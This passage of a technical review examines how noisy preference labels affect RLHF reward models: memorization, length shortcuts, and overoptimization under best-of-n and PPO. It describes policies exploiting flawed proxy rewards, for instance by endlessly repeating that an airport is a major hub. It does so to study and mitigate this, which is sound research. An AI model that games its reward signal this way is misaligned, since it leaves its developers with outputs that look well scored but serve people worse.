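This works only if the biases balance. Hiring more people who all like long answers doesn't help, and neither does giving a whole topic to one vendor whose raters share the same training. Developers can assign pairs to raters at random and shuffle the order of responses. They can't shuffle length, but they can pair responses of similar length so that a preference for long answers rarely decides the label. The reward model then learns little about length from the comparisons, though it may still favor long answers for other reasons.

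Randomizing the order also requires extra labels to offset the uniform flips that remain. A developer can buy those labels, whereas no number of them would have corrected the original bias. In the Pell Grant example, though, random assignment would change nothing, because each student already votes for what they want.

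## Whether reward models average errors out or memorize them

Extra labels can offset random errors only if the reward model averages over similar pairs, in which case the errors mostly cancel out. If it fits each label separately, it learns the wrong preference from a mislabeled pair and perhaps applies it to similar ones. Noise may also hide the subtler signs of quality, so that the model relies on shortcuts such as length. In both cases, the damage can be worse than one would expect from a small drop in accuracy.

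### From averaging to memorizing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows how averaging arises in a simplified setting, where every response has its own independent score and all scores start out equal. After one training step on the whole dataset, the gap between the scores of responses a and b is

$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\alpha\,\bigl[(n_+(a)-n_-(a))-(n_+(b)-n_-(b))\bigr]$$

where n₊ and n₋ count a response's wins and losses, and α is the step size. A response with 8 wins and 2 losses ends up 6α above one with as many wins as losses. Flipping one of those wins reduces its lead to 4α, so a single error doesn't change the order. A response with only one comparison can't move by more than α, however misleading its label. Longer training removes this protection if the network memorizes each label instead.

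In theory, averaging can overcome a lot of noise. Aouad and colleagues consider noisy Bradley-Terry raters who compare every pair of responses in a set. Each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the true reward of the top-scoring response approaches that of the best response. But responses in real datasets rarely appear in more than a few comparisons, so a reward model has to average across prompts instead.

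The number of passes over the data matters because, from the second pass on, the network can recognize pairs it has already seen. During the first pass, it can do well on a new pair only by applying what it learned from other pairs.

### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) reward models for one pass each. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

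DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the training labels were wrong in this way. Much of the loss is what one would expect from a smaller dataset, since 10% swaps make the labels about as informative as 64% as many unswapped ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which used models from 2020, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. The last column below applies that rate to the swaps:

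| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Loss expected from less data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |

The comparison is rough because the rate comes from summaries rather than conversations. But it suggests that the model averaged out most of the swapped labels and lost accuracy mainly because it had less information. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy changes little until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which supports the same interpretation.

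The average margin shrank much faster than accuracy. In Wu's fitted curves, it halved at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu concludes that accuracy doesn't reflect a serious loss of signal, but a model that averages errors out would also have smaller margins. If it matched the swapped data perfectly, its margin would halve at a swap rate of 25% on very close pairs and about 15% on pairs with a margin of 3. DeBERTa's result fits this range. Gemma's margins shrank less than this calculation predicts, and the experiment doesn't show why.

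The models' confidence also suggests averaging. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% when no labels were swapped to almost zero when half were, but high-confidence errors didn't become more common. They probably would have become more common if the model had memorized swapped labels and applied them to similar pairs.

Smaller margins alone wouldn't change which response best-of-n selects, but changes in ranking would. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs compared with the model trained on unswapped labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably also occur between two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its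 preference on 20% of pairs.

### Falling back on length

Wu's evidence for shortcuts is that scores depended more on length as the noise increased. Wu reports that the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.39 with 50% swaps. However, the first figure is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the second is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% swaps, then fell to 0.15 with 50%, where the scores were all close together.

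If noise had weakened everything the model learned by the same factor, the correlation with length wouldn't have changed. Given the increase up to 30%, subtler signs of quality must have faded faster, probably because a network needs more data to learn them. Random errors can therefore strengthen a length bias even though they are unrelated to length.

Reward models can also pick up shortcuts without added noise. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (*PaTaRM*, 2025) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model from Qwen3-8B and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. Compared with the original Qwen3-8B acting as a judge, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.6% on the easy pairs but fell from 62.8% to 56.2% on the hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

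The Bradley-Terry model's best score fell steadily as Jian and colleagues flipped more labels. But a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before giving a score, reached a higher peak with 10–20% of labels flipped. They suggest that mild noise disrupts shortcuts, the opposite of what Wu found. Peak scores are weak evidence for this, because a run that fluctuates more can reach a higher peak by chance.

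### Selecting responses with a noisy model

Wu also tested whether the swaps affected best-of-n. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models trained on swapped labels selected the responses they scored highest. A model trained on unswapped labels served as the gold reward. Selection raised the gold reward by 0.335 with no swaps, and the gain shrank to almost nothing as swaps increased to 50%.

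The gold model was trained on HH-RLHF, so it shares any errors and biases in the original labels. A reward model trained on the same labels will tend to agree with it for that reason alone. The test therefore measures how far the swaps moved the models away from HH-RLHF's labels, not how much worse the responses became for people.

Wu also notes that scores rose with n for every reward model, even the one trained with 50% swaps. This would happen with any scoring rule, including a random one, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

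### Reversing the weakest pairs

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap by margin. The "easy" condition swapped the pairs with the largest margins, and the "hard" condition swapped those with the smallest. Easy swaps left most of the signal intact, while hard swaps nearly destroyed it in both kinds of model. After easy swaps, DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. After hard swaps, it ranked 40% differently, close to the 44% that resulted from swapping half of all labels at random.

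Wu takes this as a sign that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. But the hard condition, like Li and colleagues' test with simulated robots, is harsher than a rater guessing, because it reverses all of the roughly 48,000 selected pairs.

Even so, the greater harm from hard swaps than from easy ones is puzzling, because close pairs should contain little signal to reverse and the logistic loss penalizes a contradictory label most when the model is confident. Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured the margins of the training pairs, so the result is difficult to interpret.

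Earlier work on HH-RLHF found that reversing the labels of low-margin pairs could help. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the ten models' average margin, meaning the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other response. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average still disagreed with those labels after training on them. On those pairs, the models had evidently learned more from the rest of the data than from the pairs' own labels.

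To see whether the models were right, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 lowest. They also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each one:

| Preference strength of the training pairs | Result on validation data |
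|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

Reversing the labels in the lowest 20% and retraining improved the models' results on the validation data, so even these labels contained useful information, though they tended to favor the wrong response. The second group's labels taught the model almost nothing, so they look more like raters' guesses on close pairs.

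These experiments differ from Wu's hard swaps because a negative preference strength identifies labels that contradict the models' scores, not just close pairs. If Wu had ranked pairs this way, the hard condition would have reversed many labels that were probably already wrong, which might have improved the model.

A label that disagrees with most of the dataset isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If most raters choose longer answers, a label from someone who had good reason to prefer a shorter one may also end up in the lowest group. Reversing that label would make it agree with most of the dataset but would also strengthen the length bias.

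Developers still use groups of reward models in this way. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes training a reward model in two stages. The first uses about 4 million lower-quality examples relabeled by several reward models, and the second uses about 350,000 high-quality examples. Cohere moved examples from the high-quality set to the first stage when the reward models disagreed with the human label.

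### What reward models memorize

A reward model may get a training pair right by applying a general rule, so high accuracy on training data doesn't prove memorization. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much a model's prediction for a pair depends on having trained on it. They trained 25 copies of a reward model, each on a different subset of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. A pair's counterfactual memorization is the average probability that the models trained on it give to the human choice, minus the average for the models that weren't. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the pair's memorization is 0.5.

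Verhoeven and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B and two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. The models gave most pairs high probabilities in both cases, so memorizing them was unnecessary. The researchers then looked for features that predicted memorization, such as the responses' length and tone, and how strongly people preferred one response over the other.

Memorization was highest for pairs with a clear human preference. Models trained on such a pair became much more confident in the right answer, but models that hadn't seen the pair benefited much less from the clear preference. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a good reward model would learn general rules for the clear cases and memorize only the difficult ones. They suggest that the logistic loss encourages memorizing clear pairs, because a model can lower the loss by widening margins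 on pairs it already gets right.

In PRISM, part of this result may come from the training method. The loss took into account how far apart people had scored the two responses, so the strength of a preference directly affected training. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include this information.

Memorization also reflected how researchers had built the datasets. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorization was which model had written the response. The reward models had learned to favor the style of certain language models and had to memorize the cases where people preferred a response from a less popular one. In Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference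 in their English or choice of topics that would explain the result.

The models also tended to favor longer and more complex responses on pairs they hadn't seen. They could get a pair right without training on it if people had preferred the longer response, but often had to memorize it if people had preferred the shorter one. In PRISM, the pairs with high memorization included some where people had preferred a one-word response.

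*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* claims that reward models memorize noise, but these findings complicate that claim. Raters are most likely to guess when two responses are close, yet these models memorized clear preferences more than close ones. On politically charged topics, where people often want different answers, the models gave middling probabilities whether or not they had seen the pair, as one would expect if they averaged over the disagreement.

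Some of the memorized pairs could still be mistakes, since neither dataset has true labels to check against. Others are probably valid exceptions to a shortcut. A model that has learned to favor longer answers, for example, needs to learn from the cases where a short answer is better, and a method that prevents memorization could make it ignore them. Random flips could have the same effect by making exceptions harder to distinguish from errors, which would fit Wu's finding that noise increased the reliance on length.

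### Random labels in a small dataset

Averaging should work less well when there are fewer pairs to average over. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested this kind of setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 8,677 training pairs of HelpSteer2. Raters had given each pair one of seven labels, from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other. The researchers replaced some of the labels with a random choice among the seven, which reverses a preference three times in seven and turns it into a tie one time in seven. The scores below are accuracies:

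| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With half the labels random, the model lost almost 9 points on RewardBench. In Wu's experiment, DeBERTa lost only 2.5 points at a similar rate of reversal, but it had more than 18 times as many training pairs. The tests and models also differed, so dataset size may not fully explain the gap. Still, the first model learned a good deal even with 75% of its labels random, which would be difficult if it had fitted each label separately.

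The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In a second test, the researchers moved labels one step up or down the scale, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. RewardBench scores in this test varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no consistent trend, and the drop to 0.804 with 25% random labels is barely outside that range.

The model trained for five passes over the data but didn't memorize the random labels. Its fit to the training data got worse as the noise increased, and with entirely random labels it barely improved during training. A network of this size could easily have memorized 8,677 labels, so the training settings probably prevented it. The model also used a loss designed for graded preferences, so the result may not hold for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

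### One pass or several

Other reward models get worse on a second pass over the same data. *Command A* attributes this "catastrophic collapse in performance" to reward models' tendency to memorize heavily, so Cohere made only one pass over the data in the first stage.

Verhoeven and colleagues saw a milder decline. Their models' accuracy on held-out data peaked after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a sign that the models had memorized pairs from earlier passes. The researchers chose three passes to study memorization, so their results probably overstate how much occurs in a model trained for one.

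In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. The models' predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 for nearly all pairs after about 10,000 steps with the original labels, but after only about 5,000 when the researchers first reversed the 10% of labels with the lowest preference strength. The labels that were probably wrong had slowed the growth of confidence, as the regularization view predicts, but they didn't stop it.

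Extra passes over the data aren't always harmful. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in older models, usually stopped training after one or two passes, when accuracy on held-out data stopped rising. In one analysis that continued for five passes, accuracy didn't fall much.

Wu's experiment is also limited because DeBERTa and Gemma trained on each label only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize the swapped ones. Over several passes, the same swaps might have done more damage, without the benefit of smaller margins to offset it.

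### Larger models

A larger network can memorize more labels, but it also learns more about language in pretraining and may need fewer examples to find a general rule. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the reward model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, a larger gain than from doubling the data. With gains of that size, a larger model could make up for some of the information lost to random errors.

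The evidence on whether larger models tolerate noise better is mixed. Gemma's margins withstood about twice as many swapped labels as DeBERTa's, but the two models differ in design as well as size. In Shen and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept less of its accuracy than the smaller models did when 30% of the labels were flipped.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their PRISM experiment, first run on a 1-billion-parameter model, with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on pairs it hadn't seen. The same features predicted memorization in both models, including a clear preference and which language model wrote the response. The researchers draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters, and Wu notes that the reward models used in practice typically have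 from 7 billion to more than 70 billion.

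## Whether noisy labels make a reward model easier to exploit

Noise that barely lowers a reward model's accuracy could still make the model much easier to exploit. Accuracy tests cover ordinary responses, but optimization searches for the responses with the highest scores, where a few large errors can determine the result. If noisy labels protect a reward model by holding its scores closer together, the gold reward should keep rising for longer during optimization than it does with clean labels. Experiments have mostly found the opposite, although much of the harm may come just from noisy labels containing less information.

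### Simulated raters with and without flips

Early evidence came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used language models to simulate human raters so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying people. The researchers had LLaMA 7B, a small model even then, respond to 10,000 instructions, and they collected three sets of labels on pairs of its responses. One set came from crowdworkers and another from a single GPT-4 prompt with its randomness turned off. The third came from a pool of 13 simulated raters built on three OpenAI models, and the researchers reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random.

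They trained reward models on each set and optimized against them with best-of-n, with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), and with a method that trains the language model on its own best-of-n responses. They measured quality as the share of instructions on which a response beat one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. With crowdworkers' labels, this win rate rose as the proxy reward increased, then fell. The noisy pool produced the same rise and fall, but the consistent GPT-4 labels produced no decline.

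Dubois and colleagues suspected that the raters' variability was partly responsible. They measured it by how often a rater's label differed from the majority of three others:

| Rater | Differs from the majority | Win rate eventually fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | No |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 26% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 43% | Yes |

The flips mattered more than the variety of raters. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed enough to cause a decline, while the pool of 13 without flips caused none. The researchers then varied the flip rate and used best-of-n to test the resulting reward models. The middle column below gives the number of unflipped labels that would carry the same information:

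| Flip rate | Equivalent number of unflipped labels | Win rate eventually fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | 4,200 | No |
| 25% | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | 900 | Yes, more strongly |

A smaller dataset might have produced the same pattern without any flipped labels, since Gao and colleagues had already found that less data gives a lower gold reward, but Dubois and colleagues didn't test that. They also chose 25% for their simulator because it was the lowest rate they tried that caused a decline, so the simulator's match with crowdworkers doesn't show that noise caused the decline in the crowdworker results too. The GPT-4 rater judged models trained on its own labels, so the evaluation counted any quirks in those labels as quality.

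Crowdworkers also judged models trained on each set of labels:

| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO with crowdworkers' labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| No training on preferences | 44% |
| PPO with the noisy pool's labels | 43% |

People, then, saw no improvement from training on the noisy pool's labels. The 7-point gap between the pool and GPT-4 is too large to be chance, but flipped labels may not explain all of it. Eight of the 13 simulated raters used weaker models than GPT-4, and two had instructions to favor long or short answers. Crowdworkers' labels produced the best result, even though they varied more than three times as much as GPT-4's. They reflected what people wanted, which GPT-4's labels did only in part.

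### How noise brings the decline forward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models and added label noise. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, had been trained on human labels. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained for five passes, usually over 46,000 pairs.

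With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n, even with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible when they studied the effects of model size and dataset size. Some individual reward models trained on clean labels still overoptimized, and validation loss didn't predict which ones would, since the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize.

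A simple calculation shows how flips could have this effect. Suppose the gold rewards of ordinary responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's score is the gold reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One response in 100 is odd, perhaps very long and repetitive, and has a gold reward of −2. The training data contained few responses like it, so the proxy's error on it has a standard deviation of 2.

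Flipping 25% of the labels halves the signal but leaves the random error about the same size. Relative to the signal, both errors therefore double, to 1 and 4. The average gold reward of the response that best-of-n selects is then roughly:

| n | Clean labels | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

At n = 1,000 samples, an odd response wins about 40% of the time with flipped labels and 3% with clean ones. The gold reward peaks near n = 100 with flipped labels and around n = 10,000 with clean ones. Both kinds of labels lead to overoptimization, but a researcher who stopped at 1,000 samples would conclude that only flipped labels do.

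Without the odd responses, the gold reward would keep rising with or without flipped labels, only more slowly with them. Random error of the same size everywhere makes selection less effective but not harmful. The gold reward declines only if the proxy makes larger errors on some kinds of bad response than on ordinary responses, and label noise then makes those errors larger still. In Wu's best-of-n test on HH-RLHF, the gains shrank toward zero as more labels were swapped, which shows the loss of effectiveness but not a decline.

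In one of the failures that Coste and colleagues describe, a model trained with PPO against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated over and over that the airport was a major hub.

Noise also made PPO harder to control. With 25% of the labels flipped and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which lowered performance considerably. A KL penalty of 0.01 was enough when they trained five reward models and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus an amount that grew with their disagreement.

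The five models were trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. They disagreed much more from the start when the labels contained flips, so the flips had made their scores less reliable as well as smaller. Under best-of-n, taking the plain average of the five scores prevented a decline with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Some errors may come from the flipped labels, which all five models share, and averaging can't remove shared errors.

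The cautious methods raised the final gold reward under best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages overstate the difference for a typical prompt. The method that penalizes disagreement beat a single reward model on 57% of prompts with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones. The cautious methods also helped when 35% of labels were flipped.

### Whether noise does more than shrink the dataset

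In the calculation above, flipping 25% of the labels doubles the errors, as would cutting a clean dataset to a quarter of its size. If noise has no other effect, a developer could compensate by collecting more labels. One way to test this is to compare noisy and clean datasets that should be equally informative. At a 25% flip rate, 80,000 labels should be about as informative as 20,000 clean ones, and 46,000 about as informative as 11,500.

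In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that allow this comparison. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They repeated each combination with four random seeds and had 12,600 responses per prompt to select from.

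Overoptimization was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with smaller datasets, as one would expect if flips act like missing data. But datasets that should then have matched didn't always behave alike. The proxies trained on 20,000 clean pairs showed the usual rise and fall in gold reward. Among those trained on 80,000 noisy pairs, Khalaf and colleagues found a pattern they call "reward grokking", in which the gold reward fell or stayed flat as n increased, then rose at large n. They report the same pattern for 20,000 noisy pairs, but not for any clean dataset.

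This suggests that flipped labels may do more than remove information, but four runs per combination is weak evidence. The training method could also explain the result. The rule that equates 80,000 noisy labels with 20,000 clean ones assumes that the model averages over its labels, but these proxies made five passes over the data and could have memorized individual flips. They also trained for four times as many steps on the larger dataset.

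A less visible peak doesn't always mean a better proxy. Some proxies were so poor that picking whichever of just two responses they scored higher lowered the gold reward. The resulting curve has no peak, but it is worse than one that rises before it falls. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that such proxies may be why the rise and fall was less apparent with large datasets.

Earlier work on simulated robots provides stronger evidence that a few errors can do disproportionate harm. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on comparisons of robot movements, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. One task was to feed a person with a spoon. The researchers compared perfectly consistent labels with labels containing several kinds of noise, including labels sampled from a Bradley-Terry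 model, which are wrong mostly when two movements are about equally good.

The Bradley-Terry noise changed less than 3% of the labels. Even if those errors had been uniform flips, they would have removed only about 11% of the data's information. But the robots performed far worse than with consistent labels, even though the reward models were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons. In one test, adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the robots worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. A shortage of information can't explain that, because more comparisons should have helped.

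To see what had gone wrong, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task. Their measure, called EPIC, ignores the overall scale of the scores, and smaller values mean a closer match:

| Where they measured the distance | Consistent labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Situations that arose during optimization | 0.130 | 0.164 |

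On the training data, the noisy labels gave the better reward model, which fits the argument that inconsistent choices are informative. But once the robot began to maximize the learned reward, the model trained on noisy labels did worse. A developer who compared the models only on data like their training data would have picked the wrong one.

Optimizing the noisy reward also usually took the robot further from familiar situations. In the feeding task, an estimate of this distance based on KL divergence rose from 4.7 with consistent labels to 13.2 with noisy ones. When the researchers removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as the robot's joint angles, the estimate rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. Noise may therefore do most harm when a reward model has many irrelevant features it could learn to rely on, as one that reads text does. In a task where an arm reached for a target, the distance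 rose from 6.8 to 8.9 with 7,140 comparisons but fell slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7, with 52,326.

These results may not carry over to language models. The networks had two small hidden layers and no pretraining, and the distances from the true reward are averages over three runs. The robots also often failed even when the labels were consistent. With 52,326 consistent labels, the feeding robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% when it trained on the true reward, and the reaching arm succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83%. Noise worsened a method that was already unreliable, and a pretrained reward model might be more reliable.

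### A growth law that holds with noisy labels

Recent work with larger models might seem to show that noise matters less. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest achievable gold reward grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, whether the labels are perfect or follow Bradley-Terry. They also proved that the same upper limit applies in both cases:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

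The gain is the increase in average gold reward over the original model, and σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards. K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The proof assumes gold rewards follow a bell curve.

The limit has two parts because a developer can be held back by how far the model may change or by how little is known about which responses are better. A model that stays within a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good the reward model is. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer learns nothing from them about any other response, and so can't expect to do better than the best of those 2pM. The highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p = 1 and K is large,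 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, and 75,000 allow at most 4.9.

The argument about M would still hold if the developer knew the exact gold reward of every response in the data, so noise doesn't appear in the formula. The formula can't show that noise is harmless, because it gives an upper limit without showing how close a developer with noisy labels can get to it.

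Aouad and colleagues prove a second result for a setup that compares every possible pair within a fixed set of responses and ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set contains 774 responses, each compared 773 times, so random errors largely cancel. As M grows, the gold reward lost to noise shrinks to zero, and the gain approaches the same square-root-of-log growth as with perfect labels.

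This guarantee is too loose to be useful for real datasets. If the noise is on the same scale as the spread of gold rewards, the proof allows a loss of about 30,000 standard deviations at 300,000 comparisons. That bound drops below one standard deviation only at around 10^71 comparisons. The true loss is surely much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show how much smaller. For smaller datasets, the proof guarantees the same form of growth only up to a constant that depends on the noise.

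In the experiments, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the reward models had to average across similar responses instead. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, for one pass, and recorded the highest gold reward that each one reached under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks the square-root-of-log formula explains:

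| Proxy size | Perfect labels | Bradley-Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 98.9% | 96.3% |

The fit is slightly worse with noise. For the smaller proxy, a formula that grows with log M itself fits the noisy results about equally well. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy datasets must be larger to show the expected pattern clearly.

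A good fit shows only that the peaks rise along a curve of the right shape. Their heights could still differ, because the researchers fitted the curve's starting level and slope separately in each case. The fit would be just as good if noise had halved every gain. The peaks also don't show how the gold reward changes beyond them. Developers would need a gold reward to find the best n, but they don't have one in practice, so they may go past the peak without noticing. The growth law could therefore hold even if noise lowers the peak or makes the gold reward fall faster beyond it.

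Bradley-Terry noise is also milder than uniform flips, because most of its errors fall on close pairs, where choosing the worse response costs little.

### Whether smaller margins protect

The argument that noise protects a reward model is that contradictory labels limit the margins between its scores. If flipped labels only shrank all scores by the same factor, they could neither help nor hurt under best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. But Dubois and colleagues and Coste and colleagues saw noise cause or reveal a decline under best-of-n, so the flips must have changed the order as well.

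In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty coefficient, β. Suppose response A scores 2 points more than response B. At β = 0.5, training raises the odds of A over B by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Halving the scores reduces that factor to e², or about 7.4. The original scores give the same factor at β = 1.

If the scores shrink and the developer keeps β fixed, the model will change less, which may prevent overoptimization. But a higher β would have the same effect, and Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. If that holds in general, uniformly smaller margins can't improve it either.

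Developers may also undo the protection unintentionally when they tune the KL penalty. Dubois and colleagues tuned it separately for each set of labels, choosing 0.02 for the crowdworkers' labels and 0.002 for the noisy pool's. They note that the right value depends on the scale of the scores and on when training stops. The tenfold difference is more than one would expect from noise alone, since the crowdworkers' labels were noisy too, but it shows that tuning the penalty can cancel any effect of smaller scores.

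Smaller scores can also slow training down. If a model chooses between A and B and picks A with probability π, the reward pushes it toward A with a strength proportional to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Halving the scores halves this push, so the model changes less in the same number of steps. It would reach the same point later, but the delay could look like protection in an experiment that compares models after equal training time. Many versions of PPO remove even this delay. Dubois and colleagues, for example, rescaled the training signal in each batch to a standard size. This cancels a uniform change in the scores, although halving them still makes the KL penalty larger relative to the scores.

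However, flipped labels shrink large margins most. This could protect against exploitation in a way that a stronger penalty wouldn't, because a response that the reward model overrates can't score far above the rest. But this cap is useful mainly when the penalty is already strong. With 25% of labels flipped and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, policy training can still raise the overrated response's odds against another by a factor of about 60,000.

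A more basic problem is that the cap comes from labels that contradict each other, so it applies only to responses like those in the training data, and optimization tends to move away from such responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained each proxy both to score the responses in its training data and to predict their text. They called a response unfamiliar if it contained a word or word fragment to which the proxy assigned almost no probability at that point.

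The proxies agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar responses, but only 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones. As PPO continued, the language model produced more and more unfamiliar responses, and the number of improbable words rose sharply when overoptimization began. This happened with proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 pairs labeled by a gold model. Dai and colleagues point out that such labels are more consistent than human ones, so this kind of failure can occur without human inconsistency. Human inconsistency wouldn't prevent it either, because contradictory labels on familiar responses don't limit the scores of unfamiliar ones.

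Developers can instead target exploitation directly. Dai and colleagues changed PPO to assign the lowest possible value to improbable words and leave the values of other words unchanged. The gold reward then kept rising at KL divergences where it had declined under an ordinary KL penalty. A KL penalty discourages any move away from the original model, including moves toward responses that the reward model scores accurately. Uniformly smaller margins have the same drawback.

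Developers can also make selection favor the highest-scoring response less strongly without changing the labels. Khalaf and colleagues tested a version of best-of-n that picks at random among the n responses, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). Lowering λ has the same effect as shrinking all the scores. With a well-chosen λ, the gold reward reached the same peak as under ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as n increased. Choosing λ this way requires a sample of responses with trusted scores, perhaps from a more expensive reward model. Flipped labels would also weaken the preference for high-scoring responses, but by an uncontrolled amount, and they would make the scores less accurate.

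## Label smoothing against noise-corrected losses

Developers who suspect that some of their labels are wrong, but don't know which, can keep the labels and change the loss. Of the two best-known ways to do this, label smoothing makes a reward model less confident than its labels imply, while a noise-corrected loss makes it more confident.

### Opposite changes to the same loss

Label smoothing trains the model toward a softened target, such as an 80% chance that the chosen response is better instead of 100%. A noise-corrected loss uses the flip rate ε to cancel the average effect of wrong labels. Both start from the logistic loss for the recorded label, ℓ(m), and the loss for the opposite label, ℓ(−m), where m is the margin in favor of the chosen response. Smoothing adds some of the second loss, and correction subtracts it:

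$$\text{smoothed} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \text{corrected} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, these simplify to

$$\text{smoothed} = \ell(m)+\varepsilon m, \qquad \text{corrected} = \ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

Smoothing therefore puts a charge on every unit of margin, and correction pays a bonus for it. At ε = 0.2 the charge is 0.2 and the bonus is 1/3:

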